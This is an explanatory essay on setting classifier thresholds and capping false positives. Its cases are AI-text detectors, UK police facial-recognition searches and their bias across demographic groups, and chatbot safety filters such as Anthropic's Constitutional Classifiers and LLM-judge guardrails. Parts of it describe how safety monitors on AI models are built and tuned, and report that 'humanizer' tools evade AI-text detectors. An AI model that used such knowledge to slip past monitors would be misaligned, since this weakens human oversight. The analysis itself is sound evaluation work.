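The order-statistic rule holds only if future human texts resemble the sampled ones, a limitation that Tong and colleagues note. Otherwise, the false-positive rate can far exceed its target. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The commercial Pangram flagged none of the pages that the open version had flagged, so a better detector can avoid these errors, but the institution can only find out whether its detector does by testing it on its own kind of text.

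Genre can matter as much. Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% of the human passages that Jabarian and Imas collected, at a threshold of 0.5. In the Epoch AI test, a different version flagged 10% of the fiction and 1% each of the blogs and scientific papers. False positive rates can also differ between groups of writers, as they do between demographic groups in face searches, so a cap that holds on average can fail for one group. The remedy is to sample each group separately and use the strictest threshold that any group requires. For five groups and a 1% cap, 459 texts from each would give 95% confidence that the cap holds in all five.

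Recent human writing is harder to sample than older writing because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. They warn that detectors perform unevenly across fields, but Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the natural style of those fields cannot explain theology's 27% rate. Either many recent authors used AI, or human academic prose has changed since 2015.

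Whether AI-edited text counts as AI-written is a matter of definition, which no threshold can settle. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of the 306 older abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. The instruction required at least some rewriting, which goes beyond a grammar check, but many universities would allow it. On the recent abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished texts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. If an institution permits polishing, polished texts are negatives and belong in the sample used to set the threshold. A threshold high enough to spare 99% of them would probably also miss most texts written entirely by AI.

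When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. These misses don't violate a cap on false accusations, but they leave honest students who polish their prose at far greater risk of being flagged than students who disguise AI-written text. The result depends on the humanizer, since Pangram still caught at least 95% of the texts that Jabarian and Imas put through a different one.

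Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for texts they judge to be part human and part AI. Counting that verdict as a flag can push the false positive rate above the cap. On essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants a year with its "AI" verdict alone, and 6% to 12% when "mixed" was included.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. On human-written passages under 50 words from product and restaurant reviews, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of about 3% for GPTZero and 2% for Pangram. They had only about 160 such passages, so the figures are rough. A threshold set on full essays should not be used for paragraph-long answers. The detector should either use a threshold set on a sample of such answers or give no verdict, as Turnitin does.

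Vendors can also update a detector without notice, as Epoch AI points out, and the old threshold is then no longer guaranteed to limit false accusations. Repeating the test is cheap. At Pangram's standard price of $0.05 per 100 words, scoring 299 essays of 500 words costs about $75, and scoring 29,956 costs about $7,500. Finding human-written essays to test is harder. Essays from before November 2022 can safely be assumed to be human-written, but they are increasingly old, so a university that wants current ones has to collect work its students wrote under supervision.

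## Police face searches: a threshold raised and lowered again

A threshold that keeps false matches rare on average can still produce many for one group. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that their national face-search software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported the reversal in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal police documents.

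Each search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, typically from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares the face with about 19 million photographs in the Police National Database, taken when police detained people, and returns the most similar ones. The Home Office (2025), the UK's interior ministry, reported about 25,000 searches a month in a summary of tests of the software. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. Officially, a match counts as intelligence and never as proof.

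### Two settings and two error rates

The software scores every custody image by its similarity to the suspect's picture. Two settings determine which images the operator sees. The length of the candidate list limits how many appear, and the match threshold sets the lowest score an image can have and still be listed. Without a threshold, the list is always full, even if the suspect has never been in custody and every face on it is someone else's.

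There are two error measures, for two kinds of search:

- If the suspect is in the database, the software should return that person. The share of these searches in which it does is the recall.
- If the suspect is not in the database, the software should return nobody. The share of these searches in which it returns someone is the false-positive rate.

The item to classify is therefore the whole search, and a positive is a search for someone who is in the database. Prevalence is the share of searches that are positives, which the police cannot know in advance. Unusually, a false positive harms someone whose photograph is in the database but who isn't the suspect, and the suspect remains unidentified.

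### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to run the test reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It placed one custody-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's own photograph was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not. The search pictures included selfies and phone photographs, but most were sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV.

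With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%) and second in two. The software could not process the picture in the remaining search. The candidate list could hold 200 images, but with pictures this good, the right person was among the first two in every search the software could process.

With a threshold, the results were as follows. The last four columns give the false-positive rate by group.

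| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds another 1.6% of the true matches but multiplies false positives by more than ten. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the standard error for White subjects is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one person had been mismatched. One more such person would have roughly halved the ratio. The differences between groups at 0.80 are still statistically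 significant.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 5.3% for Asian men, so a single figure for Black subjects hides most of the pattern. The rate also varied with age: it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

At 0.90 the software produced no false positives in any group, although a test on pictures of 401 people cannot show that the true rate is zero. The groups now differed in recall instead. The software found 98% of the true matches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects (83% for Black men). Lower recall helps some guilty suspects avoid identification, but it also leaves more of their victims without a result, and police use the same searches to identify missing and dead people.

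### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The national database is about 106 times larger than the test database, and each extra image is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, a search would return nobody only if it survived all 106 blocks of 180,000 images, so

**false-positive rate in the larger database = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate in the test)^(size ratio)**

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for White subjects rises from 0.04% to about 4%. The rates for Asian subjects (4.0%) and Black subjects (5.5%) both rise to about 99%, so almost every search for an Asian or Black person outside the database would return at least one wrong person. Even at a threshold of 0.85, the overall rate rises from 0.2% to 19%.

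The comparisons are not fully independent, because some faces resemble many others. A second false match for the same picture also does not raise the rate. The standard error for Black women is about twice what the same number of unrelated searches would give, so the errors clustered in certain people. The formula therefore probably overstates the growth.

The make-up of the database matters even more. The laboratory balanced its images by sex and ethnic group, but the police do not arrest equal numbers of people from each group. In the arrest figures for 2020 to 2022 that the laboratory cites, White men made up 69% of arrests in these six groups and Black women 1%. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture. If all of them did, and the database mirrored the arrests, about 190,000 images could produce false candidates for a Black woman's picture, six times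 as many as in the test. For a White woman's picture, there would be 84 times as many as in the test.

| | Rate in the test, threshold 0.80 | Size ratio within the group | Estimated rate in the national database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 6.4 | 49% |
| White women | 0.1% | 84 | 8% |

On these assumptions, the ratio between the two groups shrinks from 100 to about 6, while both rates rise. The same calculation cannot be done for White men, because the test found no false positives for them at 0.80 and the national database may hold over 400 times as many of them. A balanced test database can show which faces the software confuses, but not how often each group wrongly appears on police lists. The wave classifier's balanced image test had the same problem.

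The laboratory also estimated the makeup of the people wrongly listed as candidates. It reweighted its searches so that the suspects matched the arrest figures, then looked at the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70 in searches where the suspect was not in the database. Black women made up 9% of these wrong candidates, nine times their share of arrests, and white men made up 29%, less than half of theirs. The true shares would differ because the calculation still used the balanced database. The laboratory found that raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but makes the relative imbalance worse.

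The database also contains custody images that police hold illegally. Computer Weekly reported that an official review found hundreds of thousands of them, and that a former biometrics commissioner estimated there were probably several million. Deleting three million images would cut a false-positive rate of 4.1% to about 3.5% without changing recall for people lawfully in the database.

### Leads against false matches

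Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. According to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the change greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

For an investigator, a missed match may mean that a rapist stays free, while a wrong candidate takes up a few minutes of an operator's time. Prosecutors would call a candidate match a lead, and a low threshold suits leads as long as the human checks work. The Home Office made the same argument when it published the test in December 2025, and said that trained staff had always had to review every match. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November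 2025.

Critics point to a different harm, that police may question the wrong person about a crime because of a resemblance. Nobody knows how many people this has happened to. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the searches help only police who tolerate biased results, and told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, spoke of a "concerning in-built bias". The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem.

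Some of the disagreement is about facts. The share of searches that returned anyone fell from 56% to 14%, which could mean that the police lost many real suspects or that they stopped receiving many wrong names. Suppose the higher threshold still found 92% of true matches, as 0.90 did in the laboratory. Then the suspect was in the database in at most 0.14/0.92, or about 15%, of searches. The old threshold must therefore have returned only wrong people in at least 56% − 15% = 41% of searches, which is nearly three-quarters of those that returned anyone.

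But the 92% comes from good photographs. The laboratory notes that scores change with picture quality, and a blurred CCTV image may score low against the right person. If the higher threshold found only a quarter of the true matches in such pictures, all the lost leads could have been real. Comparing the number of confirmed identifications the police made before and after the change would settle the question.

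Evidence from Scotland suggests that real matches are rare. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that almost 98% gave no match or lead. If England and Wales had a similar success rate, the old threshold would have returned someone in 56% of searches and a useful lead in about 2%. This comparison is rough because forces may differ in the pictures they submit and in what they count as a lead.

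The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office says the software found the true match in over 99% of the test searches at the police setting. Recall was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police threshold is probably no stricter than about 0.80, where the gaps between groups are wide.

### What the inspectors found

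The low threshold is defensible only if officers treat each candidate as a lead. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined this in a November 2026 report. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces were also still keeping custody images that they should have deleted.

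These findings weaken the police's argument, because they show that a wrong candidate sometimes does more harm than wasting a few minutes of an operator's time. They do not show how often this happens, which is hard to find out because records are missing and a wrongly suspected person may never learn about the search.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold change. A lower threshold could explain the rise, as could better pictures or a larger database. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT as data shows* (2025) reports that the inspectorate had advised forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search the database before closing any investigation.

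### Why the groups cannot be equal on every measure

The demand that the software work equally well for everyone is ambiguous, because the odds identity shows that equal error rates do not give equal precision. Among searches that return someone, precision is the share in which the suspect really is in the database.

Suppose that 40% of the male suspects whose pictures police submit are in the database, but only 10% of the female suspects are, since police arrest far fewer women. If the search has a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 4% for both groups, a match multiplies the odds that a suspect is in the database by 24.75.

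| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence odds | 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 | 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 |
| Precision odds | 16.5 | 2.75 |
| Precision | 94% | 73% |

An officer who looks at a list of candidates for a female suspect should be much less confident in it, although the software treats both sexes identically. Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), makes the conflict explicit by solving the identity for the false-positive rate:

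**false-positive rate = prevalence odds × recall / precision odds**

If two groups have the same recall and precision, their false-positive rates must differ by the ratio of their prevalence odds, here a factor of six. To reach a precision of 94% for women at a recall of 0.99, the software would need a false-positive rate of 0.67%. A stricter threshold for women could lower the rate that far, but it would also lower their recall.

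The conflict disappears if prevalence is the same in both groups, or if there are no false positives, because precision is then 100% whatever the prevalence. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect: scores are calibrated in each group, positives have the same average score in both groups, and negatives have the same average score in both groups.

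The impossibility result does not justify the gaps between groups in the laboratory's test. Prevalence does not affect a false-positive rate, so the rates of 9.9% for one group and 0.1% for another come from how the software scores faces. The result does matter for correcting the gaps, because someone has to choose which measure to equalise.

For face searches, a capped false-positive rate is a better goal than equal precision. The rate can be capped for every group regardless of how many of its members commit crimes or have been arrested, as with the promise to honest students. Equal precision would let officers read every list the same way, but a person's protection would depend on the arrest rate of others in their group.

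### One threshold, one per group, or a better model

A single strict threshold is simple and protects everyone in the database, but at 0.90 it misses 8% of the true matches in good photographs and probably more in poor ones. The share missed is highest for Black suspects.

Separate thresholds for each group can keep more of the true matches. The next table uses the laboratory's results to compare a single threshold of 0.85 with a threshold of either 0.80 or 0.85 chosen for each group.

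| Group | Recall at 0.85 | False-positive rate at 0.85 | Group's own threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.85 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 98.0% | 1.2% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.80 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.80 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.0% |

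The lowest recall rises from 95.3% to 98.0%, and the highest false-positive rate stays at 1.2%. Black men gain the most, because their scores are low whether or not the two faces belong to the same person, and a lower threshold compensates for that. Black women still have the worst results. No threshold in the test gives them both a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate below several per cent. This means the software ranks their faces less well, which only a better model can change.

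Police would also struggle to apply such thresholds. They do not know an unknown suspect's ethnicity, so they would have to guess it from the picture or use the ethnicity recorded with each custody image. Either way, they would be treating people differently by race as a matter of policy, which equality law may not allow. Setting each threshold would also require enough test subjects from that group, and the laboratory had 60 Black women, far fewer than the 299 people needed to support a 1% cap.

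A better model avoids most of these problems because it makes fewer errors at every threshold, so a strict setting loses fewer leads. The Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia in an open competition, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it too. In December 2025 the ministry said police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups.

That assurance is weaker than it sounds. At 0.85, the old software's false-positive rates did not differ significantly between groups either, yet it isn't considered unbiased. A difference can fail to reach significance because the sample is small, and police may prefer a lower threshold than the one that passed. Even the best models can have false-positive rates that differ greatly between groups. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the best system available in March 2025, in which the false-positive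 rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio like that may do little harm if both rates are tiny, so buyers need to know the rates themselves at the threshold and database size they will use.

When Wilding and Boffey wrote, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can adopt it from 2027. It calls the algorithm "without bias".

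The same announcement promises a legal code of practice, mandatory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. It does not mention match thresholds. Requiring software to pass a bias test would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because the police kept the same software and changed only the threshold. The code could close this gap by requiring forces to publish their threshold and to use software only at settings that have passed the test.

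William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would judge whether each technology is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

### Live cameras in the street

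Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, has been far more precise. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in London in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, so the ten false alerts imply that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces.

Very few of those passers-by were wanted, about one in 1,600 if the cameras caught everyone on the watchlist. At such low prevalence, precision was high only because the false-positive rate was so low. Recall is unknown, since a wanted person who walks past without an alert leaves no record. The threshold was 0.6, on a different scale from the one used in the database search.

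A strict threshold suits street cameras because an alert leads officers to stop someone within minutes. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the cameras wrongly identified, says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police. In a database search, police have time to look for other evidence before they approach anyone, although the inspectors found that officers do not always do so.

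The watchlist is also much smaller than the custody database. If it held 16,000 images, searching all 19 million custody images at the same threshold would multiply the false-positive rate by nearly 1,200, to about 0.36%. Scanning the same 3.3 million faces would then produce about 12,000 false alerts instead of ten, and most alerts would be wrong.

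## Filters on chatbots: very rare dangerous requests

Perhaps one in 1,600 of the people who walk past London's face-recognition cameras is on a watchlist. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction make up a far smaller share of what people ask AI chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs filters that score each exchange (a user's request and Claude's reply) and stop it if the score passes a threshold. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics. A positive here is an exchange that would help someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

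### Two refusal rates

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original design, which uses one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The system stops an exchange if either score passes its threshold. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The improved filter, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than Claude alone.

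In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that uses less computing and also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it for a month in shadow mode, scoring live requests without blocking any, and it flagged 0.05% of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and an 87% drop in refusals.

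The 87% comes from comparing 0.38 with 0.05, but these figures measure different things. The filter raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The 0.38 leaves out requests that Claude would have refused without the filter. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the filter flagged, including any that Claude would have refused anyway.

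Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison, with live refusal rates for their own version of the 2025 design and three later ones.

| Design | Live requests refused | Computing, 2025 design = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply (2025) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
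| Probe, then a stronger classifier (2026) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The claim about computing is better supported. The final design uses 3.5% as much computing as the 2025 one, which had an overhead of 23.7%. That implies an overhead of about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports for a different Claude model.

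### Five thousand refusals for ten dangerous exchanges

Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows how many requests are dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 10 million are. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% stops about 5,000 harmless requests and at most 10 dangerous ones, so its precision is at most 10/5,010, or 0.2%.

An operator may reasonably accept this. By the net-benefit rule, the filter is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one dangerous exchange outweighs the harm of 500 wrongful refusals. Someone wrongly refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Most dangerous exchanges would not lead to an attack, but if one in 10,000 would, the filter prevents one attack for every 5 million wrongful refusals. An operator who expects such an attack to kill thousands of people would probably still keep the filter.

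The argument holds only if a flag causes nothing worse than a refusal. If the company closed accounts after a single flag, at least 499 of every 500 people it punished would be innocent. In 2025 Anthropic suggested watching for users who set off the filter repeatedly, which is safer if false alarms are spread evenly. In that case, with a false alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, a harmless user with 100 exchanges would have about a one in 50,000 chance of three or more flags.

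But the false alarms are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 filter blocked 3.4% of 1,000 everyday chemistry chats, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. At that rate, a chemist with 100 such chats would have a two in three chance of at least three flags. The filter also flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry exam set and 26% in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same recall, so the researchers attribute them more to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry than to the method.

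F1 already implied an odd trade-off between errors for card fraud, and it is useless at this prevalence. The filter that catches all ten dangerous exchanges and stops 5,000 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.004. A filter that caught only one of the ten and stopped no harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.18, about 45 times higher, despite missing the other nine.

Anthropic instead caps the false-positive rate and looks for the highest recall, as universities can with AI-written essays. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most test attacks under three caps. The refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 percentage points on harmless requests that sound harmful. The false-positive rate could not exceed 5%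 on WildChat conversations with a single request.

### What a first stage does to the class ratio

The classifiers that make the fewest errors are themselves large language models, and running one on every exchange takes a lot of compute. The 2026 design therefore uses a lighter classifier to score every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Passing an exchange on does not refuse it, so the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

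Suppose the lightweight stage has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Its recall is 19 times its false-positive rate, so by the odds identity the ratio of dangerous to harmless exchanges is 19 times as high in the traffic that reaches the strong stage as in the original traffic. If the strong stage has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 on the traffic it receives, the results are as follows.

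| | Dangerous | Harmless | Harmless per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated by the cheap stage | 9.5 | 500,000 | 53,000 |
| Stopped by the strong stage | 9.0 | 5,000 | 550 |

The strong stage can reach the overall rate of 0.05% while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. If the two stages err independently, their rates multiply:

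**overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2**

**overall false-positive rate = false-positive rate of stage 1 × false-positive rate of stage 2**

Independence here means that, among harmless exchanges, a flag from the lightweight first stage doesn't change the probability that the stronger second stage also flags the exchange, and likewise among dangerous ones. This is the label shift assumption applied between the two stages. The class ratio changes, but the harmless exchanges that the first stage flags would have to look like harmless exchanges in general. That is unlikely, because if one classifier flags a harmless question about pesticides, the other probably will too.

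If the errors overlap completely, the cheap stage escalates every harmless exchange that the strong stage would have flagged. A strong stage that flags 1% of ordinary harmless traffic then stops 100,000 harmless exchanges instead of 5,000. But if both stages miss the same dangerous exchanges, overall recall is 0.95 instead of 0.90. Multiplying the two stages' rates is always valid if the operator measures the strong stage's rates only on escalated exchanges.

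Figures from live traffic suggest that the two stages' errors overlap heavily. Cunningham and colleagues set both their single classifier for whole exchanges and the strong stage of their first two-stage design to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The screening stage of that design escalated about 10% of traffic. If the stages' errors were independent, adding the screening stage should have cut the refusal rate from 0.038% to about 0.004%, but the measured rate was 0.036%. The comparison is rough because the two strong classifiers came from different versions of Claude, but the screening stage seems to have saved computation without preventing many refusals.

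### The first threshold sets the bill

The cost per exchange is

**cost = cost of stage 1 + share escalated × cost of stage 2**

Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of exchanges that the small classifier escalates nearly equals its false-positive rate. In the first two-stage design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the escalations would have cut total compute by only about 12%.

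The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing the reply. The probe adds almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Total compute is now proportional to the share escalated, so lowering the probe's threshold until it escalated 11% would double it.

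Setting the first stage's threshold too high also lowers recall, because exchanges it passes as harmless never reach the strong classifier. If the first stage has a recall of 0.95, the system can catch at most 95% of dangerous exchanges, however good the strong classifier is.

For the first two-stage design, Cunningham and colleagues followed this logic. They set the cheap stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing, which is a floor on recall. They set the strong stage's threshold with a cap on false positives, the 0.1% of WildChat. The final design also changes how the stages combine. For an escalated exchange, the system calculates

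final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

with both scores in log odds, and compares the result with a threshold. A very confident probe can therefore outweigh a doubtful classifier. If the probe's log odds are 3 and the classifier's are −2, the final score is 0.75, or a probability of 0.68 if the scores are calibrated, although the classifier alone would give 0.12.

Averaging two scores helps most when their errors differ. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the strong classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's. Combining the strong classifier with the probe also missed fewer attacks than combining it with the small classifier. These exchanges were all attack attempts, so the result does not show how much the probe and the strong classifier overlap on harmless traffic.

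The system also scores a reply repeatedly while Claude is writing it, and stops the reply if any score exceeds the threshold. Longer replies therefore have more chances of a false alarm, as longer hospital stays did with the sepsis model. To limit this, the probe averages its scores over neighbouring words, so a single odd word cannot stop a reply.

### Thresholds from another pool of chats

A company usually sets its threshold before launch, using harmless chats that may differ from what its users will write. In September 2026, for *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Karne set the thresholds of several safety filters so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the harmless prompts in another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts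 flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of those from WildChat.

Sampling error is too small to explain this, since 1% of 10,000 is 100 prompts and chance would typically move that by about ten. The collections differ in how users write and in language, with English making up 46% of one and 79% of the other. If Anthropic's 0.05% grew by the same factors on new traffic, the filter would stop 10,000 to 18,000 harmless exchanges in 10 million instead of 5,000. It would also use more computing power if the threshold for its low-compute stage transferred equally badly.

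In Anthropic's figures, the 2025 design and the single classifier for whole exchanges both had thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live requests, respectively. Two filters that flag the same share of a public collection can therefore refuse different shares of requests in use.

A company can solve this with a shadow run, in which the filter scores live requests without blocking any. Because almost every live request is harmless, the share that the filter flags is almost equal to its false-positive rate, so the company can estimate that rate without labeling any requests. By the formula for the smallest sample, about 6,000 harmless requests with no flags are enough to support a cap of 0.05%, and a large chatbot company handles that many very quickly. The company can then adjust the threshold until the rate reaches its target, and repeat the check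 whenever its users or its model change.

### Tuning the filter or the whole system

A chatbot refuses some requests itself, so the best threshold for a filter alone may not be the best for the filter and chatbot together. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this in November 2026 by putting Jev, the commercial probability model, in front of a small open language model and running 970 prompts through the pair, 720 of them harmful. Jev had its best F1 on the prompts alone, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. The best threshold was 0.74 when the pair was judged on which prompts it answered.

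Without a filter, the language model refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts but only 3 of the 250 harmless ones. Missing a prompt that the model would refuse anyway does no harm, but blocking a harmless one denies the user an answer, which favours a higher threshold. Some of the gap may also come from scoring the whole system by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Neither threshold would suit live traffic, because three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful.

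Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a second stage. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and let the model answer those below 0.30. For scores in between, Jev checked the model's reply before the user received it.

| Rule | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Two thresholds and a check of replies | 5.6% | 4.0% |
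| One threshold, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Two thresholds and a check, all retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% |

At the original settings, the extra stage did worse than raising the single threshold to 0.765. The check of replies blocked 7 of 36 replies to harmful prompts and 6 of 43 replies to harmless ones, so its recall was only about 1.4 times its false-positive rate. Some of the harmful prompts had received harmless replies, which makes the check look worse than it was. But the middle band consisted of the prompts that were hard for Jev to classify, and a second check by the same model added little.

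The retuned thresholds look better partly because the researchers chose and tested them on the same prompts. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts with a 10% cap on refusals of harmless prompts, the system refused 14 of the 100 harmless prompts in the rest, a sample small enough that chance plays a part. The order-statistic rule, which gives 95% confidence of keeping the cap, would have allowed at most 8 refusals among the 150 harmless prompts used for tuning, instead of 15.

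### Guarantees for missed attacks

An operator might prefer a guarantee about the dangerous exchanges themselves, such as missing no more than 10% of them. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for this when the filter is a general-purpose language model that answers only "block" or "allow". Such a filter gives no score, so it has no threshold to move, and the operator can adjust only the written instructions. The goal is to let through as many harmless texts as possible while capping the share of attacks missed, which is the reverse of the goal for AI-written essays.

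Their simpler procedure works in four steps.

1. Write 20 candidate instructions, using one set of labelled examples.
2. Run each candidate on a separate set of attacks and count the misses.
3. Calculate the highest true miss rate that is still plausible given that count (the Clopper–Pearson bound), and discard every candidate whose bound exceeds the cap.
4. Of those left, choose the one that lets through the most harmless texts.

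Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. For 90% overall confidence, the procedure allows each candidate a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly instead of 10%. A candidate that misses nothing must then be tested on 51 attacks to support a 10% cap on its miss rate, and on 528 to support a 1% cap.

The researchers tested caps of 10%, 20% and 30% on misses, using two language models as filters on two collections of texts that try to hijack a chatbot. The simpler procedure found no acceptable instructions in 4 of the 12 settings. A second procedure, which rewrites the instructions in response to the test results and corrects for reusing them, found acceptable instructions in all 12. Every accepted filter stayed within its cap on new test data. With one model on the harder collection, a 10% cap on misses meant blocking 42% of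 harmless texts, and a 30% cap meant blocking 14%. These texts are much harder to classify than ordinary chats, but the gap between 14% and Anthropic's 0.05% shows how much a strict cap on one error can raise the other.

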